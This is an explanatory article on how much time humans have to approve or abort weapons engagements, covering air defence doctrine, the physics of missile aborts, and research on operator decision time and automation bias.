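# Timing limits on human intervention in weapons engagements: decision time, communication delay and override design

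## The timing problem and the terms needed to describe it

An engagement is the sequence of events from detecting a target to a weapon's effect on it. In modern air defence, computers carry out much of that sequence while people supervise, approve or cancel what the computers propose. Whether those people can prevent a mistaken attack depends on time as well as on training, judgement and authority. Someone has to notice that the attack is wrong, decide to stop it and get the order to the weapon, and the weapon has to respond before the attack becomes irreversible. If these steps take forty seconds and only thirty remain, the person cannot stop the attack, even if the rules clearly give them the authority to do so.

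Air defence supplies much of the vocabulary for this problem because armed forces have used partly automatic weapons under short time limits there for decades. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite a count of at least 89 militaries that use air defence systems. They catalogued 28 such systems and looked more closely at four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue from this evidence that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, partly because of speed and partly because of the complexity of the tasks and the demands on operators. Because they chose the four systems for their failures, the study shows that control can break down in this way, but not how often. Finding out whether a given system has the problem requires measuring the times involved.

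### One engagement, stage by stage

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), its field manual on air and missile defence, divides an engagement into six stages: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. An example makes them easier to follow. A missile battery defends an airfield. At time zero its radar picks up an object 60 km away, flying towards the airfield at 300 metres per second. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

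Detection establishes only that something of possible military interest is in the air. An operator or a computer then turns the radar returns into a track, a digital representation of the object that units can share. The next step is to identify the object as friendly or hostile. A person can do a lot at this point without using a weapon. *JWP 3-63*, an archived air defence publication from the British defence ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), separates several powers that a commander can keep or delegate, including the authority to assign a track its identity, to have someone establish that identity by eye, to divert an aircraft, and to order an engagement. Using any of the first three well may make an engagement unnecessary.

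Threat evaluation means working out what the object is heading for, and where and when it will strike. Weapon assignment pairs the object with a launcher and, where necessary, a sensor. Then whoever holds engagement authority decides whether to fire. The Army uses "kill chain" to mean the linked commanders who can authorise firing, so a longer kill chain in this sense means that a request may have to pass through more people.

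In the Army's scheme, the "engage" stage starts at launch, or at the pull of a trigger, and ends when the missile, bullets or warhead fragments hit. A person's options during this stage depend on the missile. Some missiles need support in flight from a ground sensor, such as the Patriot system's radar. Others, such as the Stinger, are "fire and forget", meaning that they guide themselves to the target after launch and the crew has no further part in the flight.

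Assessment can give people another chance to intervene. In what the U.S. Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires once, checks the result and fires again only if the target survives and time permits. A person who has noticed a mistake can use the pause to withhold the second missile. A salvo sends two missiles almost together, without this pause. The Army prescribes it when time is too short for anything slower, so time pressure removes chances to intervene as well as shortening them.

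### Permission, veto and advance authorisation

A person can hold authority over an attack in three ways. Permission means the system does not fire until a person approves. A veto means the system fires unless a person stops it in time. Advance authorisation means a person approves attacks beforehand, within set limits of time, area and target type, and each attack then needs no further approval.

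These arrangements differ most when the person does nothing or acts too late. If the system needs permission to fire, the missile stays on its launcher and a real threat may get through, whereas if it fires unless vetoed, the missile launches and may hit the wrong aircraft. The choice between the arrangements depends on which error is worse, given the threat and what other aircraft are in the area.

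Public debate instead refers to a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Permission corresponds only loosely to "in" and veto to "on", while advance authorisation is closest to "out of". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. There, "in the loop" means a semi-autonomous weapon, one that engages only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. This category includes fire-and-forget missiles, so a weapon can have a human "in the loop" even if nobody can recall it after launch.

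"On the loop" means that operators can monitor an engagement and halt it, but the phrase carries no information about how many seconds they have. "Out of the loop" covers weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated them. Even these must, under the directive, complete their engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask for more operator input. Limits of that kind are what make advance authorisation more than a blank cheque. (Legal standards of human control are a separate matter.)

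Human control can differ between the functions of a single weapon. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish triggering, targeting, navigation and mobility, and note that a precision-guided munition may move and trigger on its own even though a person chose its target. They also quote a US delegation's warning that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike exercises little judgement. Requiring a person's permission therefore doesn't guarantee that the person makes a decision about the strike.

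Armed forces had versions of all three arrangements before the loop vocabulary became common, mostly as relations between one headquarters and another. *JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine on countering air and missile threats, describes three modes of control for surface-based defences:

- In centralised control, the firing unit must request permission from a higher echelon for each track. This is the normal mode against aircraft.
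- In decentralised control, the higher echelon watches and steps in by exception, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft. The British manual uses the phrase "control by veto" for a similar power.
- In autonomous operation, the unit has lost all communication with its headquarters, and its commander fights on under existing rules and earlier directives.

One engagement can combine these arrangements. A battery's crew may have to approve every launch, while a distant headquarters can only veto the crew's decisions. Anyone who describes a system as "human in the loop" therefore needs to specify which human, and at which level of command.

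Weapons control status, a standing instruction about when units may fire, is an old form of advance authorisation. Under DCDC's definitions, "weapons free" lets a unit fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at what it has identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a formal order. A commander can restrict any of them to a sector or a period. "Weapons free" permits fire at an unidentified airliner and "weapons tight" does not, so whoever sets the status may make a large part of the decision about that airliner hours before it appears on a screen.

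### Two deadlines

The last launch moment is the latest time a defensive weapon can leave its launcher and still intercept the threat. The point of no return is the last moment someone can prevent a weapon already in flight from harming its target. These are different deadlines, but people often speak of "the time available" as if they were one.

In the airfield example, suppose the defenders must hit the object at least 6 km out. It reaches that distance at 180 seconds. An interceptor that averages 600 metres per second needs 10 seconds to get there, so the last launch moment is 170 seconds. The object first behaves like an attacker at 120 seconds, when it descends and ignores a radio warning. The intervention window for permission runs from that first available sign to the last launch moment and lasts 50 seconds.

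Suppose that the battery fires early, at 140 seconds. The interceptor will meet the object at 160 seconds, about 12 km from the airfield. If a destruct command works until three seconds before impact, the point of no return is at 157 seconds. At 145 seconds the radar receives a transponder reply that identifies the object as an airliner. The window for stopping the attack is then 12 seconds, about a quarter of the window for permitting it. If the battery had fired a missile that nobody could recall, the point of no return would have been the launch itself, and the transponder reply would have come five seconds too late.

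Defenders who miss the last launch moment lose a chance to intercept, but missing the point of no return kills whoever is in the wrong place. Reviewers who check only the last launch moment can approve a system in which no one could ever call off a missile.

### The timing condition

Five intervals have to fit into the window, whichever deadline closes it:

**display delay + decision latency + command delay + delay of the outgoing order + weapon response ≤ intervention window**

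Display delay is the time between an event and its appearance to the person who must act on it. Decision latency is the time that person takes to give an order after seeing the relevant information. Command delay is the time that requests and orders spend passing between people, including any wait for someone to be free. Outgoing delay is the time the order takes to travel through processors and links to the weapon. Display delay and outgoing delay together are the communication delay. Weapon response is the time the weapon takes to carry out the order, whether that is to launch or to become harmless. When the order is to stop an attack, the sum of the five intervals is the stop time.

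In the airfield example, permission takes 43 seconds with illustrative values of 4 seconds for display, 20 for the decision, 12 for command, 2 for the outgoing interval and 5 for the weapon response. The window is 50 seconds, so the order arrives with 7 seconds to spare. The window for stopping the missile is 12 seconds. With a weapon response of only 2 seconds, the display, command, outgoing and response intervals still add up to 20 seconds, so the attempt fails even if the decision takes no time. If the operator at the console may send the destruct command without asking a superior, the 12 seconds of command delay disappear and 4 seconds remain for the decision. Whether a person can recognise an error in 4 seconds has to be measured.

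Command delay is the interval that organisations can change without buying equipment. DCDC advises a control structure as "flat" as practicable, and early delegation to the level that can react fastest. Consistent with this, *JP 3-01* allows authority to engage cruise missiles and drones to go down to the lowest short-range units, while authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a non-authoritative doctrine advisory, warns that coordination among local, state and federal agencies could delay the defence of bases inside the United States. However, delegation may remove a superior with a better picture of the situation from the chain. *JP 3-01* recommends centralised control to reduce the risk of firing on friendly aircraft.

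### Why the slow cases matter more than the average

Each of the five intervals takes a range of values. An operator may recognise one track immediately and need longer for the next, a link may be carrying light or heavy traffic, and a commander may be free or on another call. The window also varies, because threats differ in speed and become detectable at different distances.

Suppose the operator in the permission example needs 15 seconds in nine cases out of ten and 65 seconds in the tenth. The average is still 20 seconds, so the average total is still 43 seconds, 7 seconds inside the 50-second window. But the actual total is 38 seconds in nine cases and 88 seconds in the tenth, so one engagement in ten misses its deadline.

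The tenth case is also unlikely to be random. An ambiguous track slows the operator, who then asks a superior, and the superior may be busy with the same raid and using the same crowded network. When delays grow together, an analyst who treats them as independent will underestimate the longest total delays, because the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance of every pair of terms. Ambiguous tracks are also the most likely to turn out to be airliners or friendly aircraft. The timing condition therefore has to hold in the hard cases, because they are the reason for having a person there.

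### Orders to stop firing

The wording of an order to stop an attack matters because similar phrases can have opposite effects on a missile in flight. The DCDC manual gives two such orders, "hold fire" and "cease fire". Its glossary adds "cease engagement", taken from AAP-6, NATO's glossary of terms. DCDC withdrew the manual in March 2019 without a direct replacement, so it is evidence of what the terms have meant but not an authority for current operations. The American *Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes*, in an undated copy appended to an intercept textbook, give "hold fire" the same meaning.

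| Order | Source | Effect on further firing | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | DCDC | Do not open fire, or cease firing | Crews must destroy them |
| Hold fire | *Multiservice Tactical Brevity Codes* | Emergency order to stop firing on a designated target | The order includes their destruction |
| Cease fire | DCDC | Do not open fire, or cease firing | They continue to intercept |
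| Cease engagement | NATO's AAP-6, in DCDC's glossary | Stop the firing sequence against a designated target | Guided missiles continue to intercept |

Of these, only "hold fire" is an order to stop a missile already in flight. "Cease fire", by definition, lets such a missile continue, so an officer who calls it on discovering that the target is an airliner has not ordered the missile stopped. "Weapons hold" can also be confused with "hold fire", but it is a standing status whose definition contains no instruction about missiles in flight, whereas "hold fire" is an immediate order that applies whatever the status. Even "hold fire" cannot stop a weapon that is unable to receive or carry out a command after launch.

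The weapon control orders in the British manual are "hold fire", "cease fire" and "engage". "Break engage", a naval phrase for breaking off an engagement, is not among them. The phrase does not specify whether a missile already in flight continues, so any procedure that uses it has to define it, and crews need to know the definition before they hear the phrase used.

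## Finding the moment after which an attack cannot be stopped

An order to stop a weapon in flight works only while someone can still change the weapon's course, cut off a signal its guidance needs, or destroy it. A bullet can't be stopped once the gunner pulls the trigger, while some cruise missiles can be stopped until the final seconds of a long flight. A reviewer has to find the last moment when each weapon, and sometimes each variant, can be stopped before asking whether a person could act in time.

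### Bullets, shells and lasers

Nobody can recall a bullet or an unguided shell, so each round's point of no return is the moment of firing. Suppose a ship's gun fires at an aircraft 2 km away, with shells that average 1,000 metres per second (all figures here are illustrative). Each shell takes two seconds to arrive, and the gunner cannot stop it during that time. A cease-fire order still prevents later rounds, but if the gun fires 50 rounds a second and the order takes three seconds to reach it, it fires another 150 rounds before the order arrives.

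Laser light covers the same 2 km in about seven millionths of a second, so light that has left the weapon cannot be stopped. But the weapon typically has to hold its beam on one spot for some seconds to burn through a structure, and an operator who switches it off early may leave the target scorched but still flying. It is safest to treat the shortest exposure that could do serious harm as the point of no return. That may be much shorter than the time needed to destroy the target, because a pilot's eyes are more vulnerable than an airframe.

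Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a skilled archer who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, but cannot influence the arrow after releasing it. Devitt argues that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and on what could change in the meantime, such as a child walking into the targeted building. If a weapon cannot be influenced after firing, every remedy has to come before firing: a shorter range, a faster projectile, or a rule against shooting where the scene could change during the flight.

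### Missiles that depend on the launcher's radar

Some missiles use semi-active guidance, which means they home on radar energy reflected from the target while the transmitter stays on the ship or on the ground. The US Navy's Standard Missile is one example. *Standard Missile*, a 1981 article by Witte and McDonald on its guidance, describes a shipboard radar called an illuminator, which points a narrow beam at the target. A receiver in the missile measures the direction and closing speed of the reflections, and a computer turns those measurements into steering commands. If the crew switches off the illuminator, the missile loses the signal it steers by.

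The usefulness of cutting the illumination depends on the missile's version. The older SM-1 homes on illumination reflected from the target from shortly after launch until the end of its flight, so cutting the illumination can affect it for almost the whole flight. The SM-2, when fired from a ship with the Aegis combat system, spends the middle of its flight under the ship's command. The ship tracks both missile and target, calculates the steering and transmits it to the missile, which acknowledges receipt over a return link. The ship assigns an illuminator and tells the missile to search for the target only near the end of the flight. Before then there is no illumination to cut, so to stop the missile the crew has to use the command link or withhold the illuminator and the instruction to search.

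According to Witte and McDonald, the SM-2 needs its homing phase because midcourse guidance cannot consistently bring it within the lethal radius of its warhead. A missile that never homes will therefore probably miss, but it could still pass close enough to do harm.

The missile may also be able to follow signals other than the illuminator's. Both versions can home on jamming that the target transmits, and they switch to it automatically when they cannot identify the reflected signal. In *Standard Missile*, a later history of the programme, Montoya (2001) adds that the SM-2 Block IIIB, operational since 1997, can home by radar or by infrared. A missile that steers by the target's heat does not need an illuminator. The U.S. Navy's *Standard Missile* fact sheet lists both kinds of homing under the name SM-2, so the specification "SM-2: stop by ending illumination" may be correct for some of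 the SM-2s on a ship and wrong for others.

Even where the illuminator is the only signal, cutting it late achieves little. The missile steers by proportional navigation, which is meant to put it on a collision course, a heading that leads to the target without further steering if both fly straight. If the crew cuts the illumination one second before impact and the missile then coasts, gravity pulls it about 5 metres below that course. The drop is about 20 metres if the crew cuts it two seconds before impact, and about 44 metres at three seconds. If the warhead is dangerous at 20 metres (an illustrative figure), the crew has to cut the signal more than two seconds before impact, and earlier still to leave a margin. This simple model assumes that the target does not turn and that the missile does not search for it again. The manufacturer has to state what the missile does when it loses its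 signal, and someone has to test that statement.

### Missiles that accept new orders in flight

A two-way data link lets people send a missile new instructions long after launch. The *Tomahawk* page of NAVAIR, the US Navy's air systems command, describes such a link on the Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile, which entered service in 2004. Controllers can switch the missile by satellite to any of 15 preprogrammed targets or send it to any other GPS coordinates.

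Raytheon (2015), the manufacturer, reported a test of this arrangement. A Tomahawk fired from the destroyer USS Gridley photographed an area to show battle damage, sent the image to fleet headquarters and then circled until controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point on a Navy range. Because the test was planned and the missile circled while the controllers worked, it does not show how fast an officer could redirect a missile that was already closing on the wrong building.

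Retargeting a missile is also not quite the same as stopping it, because it still carries a warhead and has to come down somewhere. To use retargeting as an abort, planners need a harmless destination that the missile can reach with its remaining fuel, preferably among the alternates they load before launch. Searching for an empty place only after someone has noticed the mistake uses up part of the intervention window.

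The other possibility is to destroy the missile in flight, as the British "hold fire" order requires. A test record kept by the Washington research institute CSIS includes a March 2004 test in which the testers fired two PAC-3 missiles, a type of Patriot interceptor, at a single target. The first hit it, and the second then self-destructed. The entry does not give the cause. If the second missile's own computer ended the flight because the target was gone, this was an automatic safety function. That function would not protect an airliner fired on by mistake, because the airliner would still be there until a missile hit it. The self-destruction would count as an override only if it was ordered from the ground.

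It is similarly unclear what happened to the second missile that the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at American jets by mistake in December 2024. The Washington Times (2025) reports that it deactivated before impact, whereas Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that its motor burned out and it passed just behind the aircraft and exploded in the water.

### Loitering munitions and drones that finish alone

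A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead. It can circle while its operator looks for a target, and then dive. AeroVironment claims on its *Switchblade 600* product page that operators of this anti-armour weapon can abort "at any time" and then attack the same target or a different one. If an abort does not waste the weapon, an operator with doubts loses little by breaking off and looking again.

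"At any time" is the maker's claim and cannot be literally true, because a weapon one metre from a tank has no room to turn. A buyer should ask for the shortest distance at which an abort has worked in tests, at full diving speed and with the link delay the unit expects in service.

The operator also does not have to steer such a weapon all the way to its target. Warrior Maven's *Tank Destroying Switchblade Drone Now More Lethal Multi Domain* describes how the operator identifies the target on the video feed and the Switchblade then guides itself in using the pixels on that target. The link may still carry an abort command during this stage. But a drone that can guide itself could also finish an attack after its link has failed, and its designers have to decide whether to allow that.

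If a drone continues its attack after losing its link, the operator can no longer stop it from that moment, and nobody chooses when that moment comes. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second drops behind a row of buildings and loses its link 500 metres from the target. For the next 20 seconds, the operator sees nothing and cannot intervene. Some drones instead switch to onboard guidance at a planned distance from the target. The operator then knows when the last chance to stop the attack will come, although the time without control may be just as long.

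Devitt's distinction between human control and human intent is useful for describing this last stretch. She writes that an arrow with automatic stabilisers that return it to its programmed path is not under human control but does act in accordance with human intent, and she places Tomahawks and loitering munitions in the same category. That intent is whatever the operator wanted at the last moment of contact, and it may be 20 seconds out of date.

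The alternative is for the drone to break off its attack when the link fails. Devitt considers an autonomous drone that normally has several ways to confirm a target, including a human operator. She suggests that if it loses communications and has only its own camera and software, it may no longer have enough justification to attack and may have to withdraw. The case for withdrawing is strong when the drone would be without a link for a long time and civilians could enter the area, but weaker when it is two seconds from a tank in an open field, because little can change in that time. Withdrawing whenever the link fails would also end legitimate attacks.

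### Why a working abort can come too late

An abort can function exactly as designed and still fail to save anyone, because the weapon needs room to turn away. A missile that flies at speed *v* and can accelerate sideways at *a* turns in a circle of radius *r* = *v*²/*a*. To pass a target at distance *d*, it has to begin its turn when it is still this far away:

**distance needed = √(2*rd* + *d*²)**

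A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second that can turn at twice the acceleration of gravity (illustrative figures) has a turning radius of about 3.2 km. To miss a building by 500 metres, it must start turning about 1.9 km away, a little over seven seconds before impact. If it starts turning three seconds before impact, it passes less than 90 metres from the building, which may not help at all if the warhead is large and the fuze works. Slow weapons are much easier to call off. A loitering munition that dives at 50 metres per second and turns at three times the acceleration of gravity (also illustrative) can miss by 20 metres if it starts turning just over one second before impact.

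In these examples, the point of no return is the latest moment the turn can begin. That deadline already allows for the time the turn takes, so weapon response should cover only the time from the order's arrival to the start of the turn. Counting the turn twice makes a system look slower than it is, while leaving it out entirely makes an abort look possible when it isn't.

Destroying a missile avoids the need to turn it, but the debris still has to land somewhere. As an illustration, if a missile breaks up at a height of 500 metres while flying level at 250 metres per second, its pieces take about ten seconds to fall. Without air resistance they would land 2.5 km further on. Air resistance shortens that distance considerably, especially for light fragments, but a heavy piece such as an engine may travel a long way. When the target is an aircraft, the fragments of a destroyed interceptor keep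 moving towards it, which is why the destruct command in the airfield example stopped being useful three seconds before impact. Over a town, the last acceptable moment to destroy a missile may come well before it nears its target, because the debris could hit people living under the flight path.

The fuze also makes an attack harder to stop. The Standard Missile carries a small radar that senses a nearby target, and the missile then calculates when to detonate its warhead. Witte and McDonald also describe a contact fuze, which detonates the warhead if the missile hits the target first. Neither fuze needs a signal from the ship, so a missile that has lost its guidance can still explode if it drifts close enough to the aircraft. An abort has to make the missile miss by more than the distance at which the fuze and warhead are dangerous, or disable the warhead as well as the steering. A specification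 that requires only that the missile "break off" does not specify either.

### The last launch moment for a ship under attack

For a ship defending itself against a low-flying missile, the last launch moment depends first on the curvature of the Earth. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile skimming the sea stays hidden below the horizon until it is quite close. The distance to the horizon from a height *h* is about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the radius of the Earth. Engineers usually increase *R* by a third, because the atmosphere normally bends radar waves slightly downwards. With heights in metres and the answer in kilometres, the distance at which a radar can first see a missile becomes:

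**radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)**

For an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres (all figures in this example are illustrative), that gives 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 27.6 km.

Suppose the ship must intercept the missile no closer than 2 km, with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. At 300 metres per second, the incoming missile takes about 85 seconds to cover the 25.6 km to that point. The interceptor needs just over two seconds to fly 2 km, so the ship must launch it no later than about 83 seconds after the missile crosses the horizon. If the missile flies at 900 metres per second, it covers the same distance in about 28 seconds, and the ship must launch within about 26. Such speeds are realistic, since the U.S. Army manual's table of threats to surface targets includes weapons that reach Mach 3, roughly 1,000 metres per second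 near sea level.

These times are upper limits because they assume that the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon and that one interceptor is enough. If the crew wants time to fire, check the result and fire again if needed (shoot-look-shoot), it has to launch the first interceptor sooner. With five seconds for the check, the last moment for the first launch moves from 83 seconds to about 74 against the slower missile, and from 26 to about 12 against the faster one, which removes more than half of the time available for the first decision.

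Waiting until the last launch moment leaves practically no chance of stopping the interceptor, because one launched at 83 seconds is in the air for only about two seconds. If the crew launches as soon as the slower missile appears, the interceptor flies for about 23 seconds. An abort might work during much of that flight, but the crew has fired without any time to identify the target. At these speeds, each second of waiting shortens the interceptor's flight by only a quarter of a second. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the extra time helps people identify the target.

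Earlier detection gives the crew more time before the launch, but it does not change where the incoming missile is at the last launch moment. A second ship 20 km closer to the threat, with the same antenna height, detects the missile when it is 47.6 km from the defended ship. An aircraft at 3,000 metres has a horizon about 235 km away, but its radar may not pick out a small missile against the sea at that distance, so the table assumes detection 100 km from the ship.

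| First detection (illustrative) | Distance from the defended ship | Time to last launch, missile at 300 m/s | Time to last launch, missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's own radar | 27.6 km | 83 s | 26 s |
| Second ship, 20 km forward | 47.6 km | 150 s | 48 s |
| Aircraft's radar | 100 km | 324 s | 107 s |

The defended ship gets this extra time only if the information reaches it quickly and its crew can act on it. Montoya describes a network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, that lets a ship fire at a target beyond its own radar horizon using data from a companion ship further forward. The forward ship can also take control of the missile for the last part of its flight. To stop the attack when the forward ship is illuminating the target, the crew that launched the missile has to ask that ship to end the illumination. This adds command delay when there is least time for it.

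A ship can also lose the radar data it receives from an aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems on the night of the incident. The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A crew's procedure therefore has to work within the 83 or 26 seconds that the ship's own radar can provide, or state what the crew must do differently when the aircraft's data stops arriving.

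## Measuring how long a person needs to decide

The 83 or 26 seconds a ship's own radar can provide must cover all five intervals in the timing condition. Engineers can measure most of those intervals on a test bench, but decision latency depends on who is at the console and what that person is looking at. It includes the time the person takes to notice a change, work out what it means, choose a response and give the order.

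Measurement of decision time should start when the information appears on the display. If it starts when the operator looks at the display, any time the operator spent looking elsewhere after the information appeared is counted in neither decision time nor display delay.

The parts of a response take very different amounts of time. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites an experiment in which an automated car asked its driver to take over. On average, drivers looked up after 0.5 seconds and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but needed about 3 seconds to check the mirrors, so they were physically ready to act before they knew what was around them.

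### Why reaction times are too short

The simplest test of speed is to press a button when a light comes on. Young adults typically take 0.2 to 0.25 seconds. If there are several lights, each with its own button, the time grows with the logarithm of the number of lights. This is Hick's law, often written as:

**choice time = *a* + *b* × log₂(*n* + 1)**

Here *n* is the number of equally likely options, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to the person and the task. With illustrative values of *a* = 0.1 seconds and *b* = 0.15 seconds, the choice takes 0.25 seconds with one option, 0.4 with three and 0.55 with seven.

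An operator who must either fire or hold fire has two options, so Hick's law gives about a third of a second. It gives the same answer for a bomber diving at the ship and for an airliner that has strayed from its route, because the number of options is the same. People in a reaction test know beforehand what each light means, but an air defence operator has to work out what the radar track means, which is most of the task. Hick's law is still useful for the final step, in which the operator picks the right control out of several.

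Radiology provides a closer comparison. Lu, Coster and de Winter also cite an experiment in which radiologists saw an X-ray image for a quarter of a second. They detected 70% of obvious cancers, compared with 98% when they could look for as long as they liked. For subtle cancers the figures were 30% and 74%. Experts can recognise a lot at a glance, but rushing reduces their accuracy most in difficult cases.

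### How long it takes to understand a scene

Mica Endsley, an American human-factors researcher, divides situation awareness into three levels, which are perception, comprehension and prediction. In the airfield example, an operator at the first level knows that a track is descending and has not answered the radio. A person can read every number on the screen correctly and still not get beyond this level. At the second, the operator recognises that this behaviour fits both an attack and an airliner with a failed radio heading for the nearest runway. At the third, the operator predicts where the object will be in 20 seconds and what it would do next under each explanation.

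Lu and colleagues measured how these levels build up over time. They showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of motorway traffic, seen from the driver's seat. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and marked each as faster or slower than their own. Their errors in the number and position of the cars stopped shrinking once the clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their errors about speed were still shrinking at 20 seconds. Predicting where a car will be requires knowing its speed, so prediction probably takes longer than getting a sense of the layout.

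People in that experiment only had to watch. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator study in which some drivers had to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard, while others drove manually throughout. According to Lu, Coster and de Winter, the drivers who took over needed at least 8 seconds to spot a possible pedestrian as reliably as the manual drivers.

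In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) showed 32 people similar clips, some of which contained a stationary car straight ahead. This danger made no major difference to how well people reconstructed the scene, except in one-second clips, where it made them worse. The researchers think the threat kept people from looking in the rear-view mirror. They also found only low to moderate correlations between how well people reconstructed the scene and whether they chose the right manoeuvre. A test that stops timing when an operator can describe the situation therefore does not measure the time needed to reach a correct decision.

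### Taking over from automation

The largest body of timing data comes from drivers who take back control of a car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time ran from the warning, or from the start of the critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

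Comparisons within experiments show what makes people slower or faster. The figures for closed eyes and for sound each come from five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 s longer |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
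| Warning by sound instead of by sight alone | 1.41 s shorter |

Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time. A trial with a generous deadline therefore overstates how long people need when they hurry. If the deadline is tight, the recorded responses may be fast but poor. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

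Practice effects are a particular problem when testing weapon operators. Most of the driving experiments used the same participants in several conditions, and people who know a test is coming are ready for it. An operator who meets a false target once in five years has had no such preparation. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, so they make people look faster than they are.

The 2.72-second mean is also of little use as a design figure because collisions depend on the slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe. Claims Journal (2017) reports an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. The researchers advised designing for the whole range instead of the mean or median.

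Several of these findings should carry over to weapons because they concern people rather than cars. People are physically ready to act before they understand the situation, they take longer when distracted, they respond faster with practice, and groups with a long average response time usually have a wide spread of times too. The times themselves do not carry over, because a driver sees the hazard through the windscreen, whereas an air defence operator sees a symbol and may have to ask someone else what it represents. The object may also be disguised as something else. However, operators train for the task and often work in teams, which may make them quicker. Only trials with real operators using their actual displays can settle which of these differences matters most.

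Drivers can also often brake safely before they fully understand the situation, whereas weapon operators may have no safe first move. An operator who may call off an attack on suspicion alone has a similar option, provided there is time to attack again if the target proves hostile. An operator deciding whether to permit firing does not, because that decision has to be right before the operator acts. Operators can therefore decide to stop an attack faster than they can decide to launch one against the same track, but only if the rules allow them to stop first and justify it later.

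### Watching a system that is usually right

Operators who supervise an automatic system spend most of their time waiting. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer stepping round a dial and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, a decline in performance that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A response time measured ten minutes into a shift may therefore not hold in the third hour, and some operators will not notice the signal at all.

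A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. A person may make an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, such as approving a launch against a friendly aircraft, or an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert. Errors of omission are the greater danger when the system fires unless a person vetoes the engagement.

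Making the system more accurate does not necessarily solve this, because people who rarely catch a mistake have little reason to keep looking for one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Kahn and her colleagues tested errors of commission on a simple friend-or-foe task. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public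 of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, the cadets changed their answer to match it in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. The estimates adjust for differences such as age and practice scores. The researchers suggest that military training may explain the gap, although they cannot prove it. Skill may also contribute, because people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets got 77% of the aircraft right, while the public got only 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers.

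The public sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people's willingness to follow an AI rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of the technology increased. Those with the least background changed their answer after AI advice in 20% of cases. The figure peaked at 25% among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Because a change could be towards the right answer or the wrong one, these figures measure willingness to switch, not error. Even so, the peak among people with limited background is a reason not to assume that a short introduction to AI makes operators more careful.

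Both experiments fixed the time allowed and recorded the answers, so neither measured how long people need to decide. Participants had less time for the harder pictures, which also had more hidden features, so the effect of losing three seconds alone is unknown. Participants also made their decisions with no lives at stake.

Research in other fields is mixed on how time pressure affects people who have AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)*, an experiment in pathology, found that participants relied more on the AI when they were short of time, which seemed to make the damage worse when it was wrong. But the AI also appeared to offset some of the harm that time pressure did to their overall performance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend (2025)*, a study of emergency medicine, describes earlier work in which people instead accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time. It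 also cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, if they saw the AI's advice before forming their own judgement. Showing the advice first could save time in an engagement, but the operator would have no independent judgement to compare it with.

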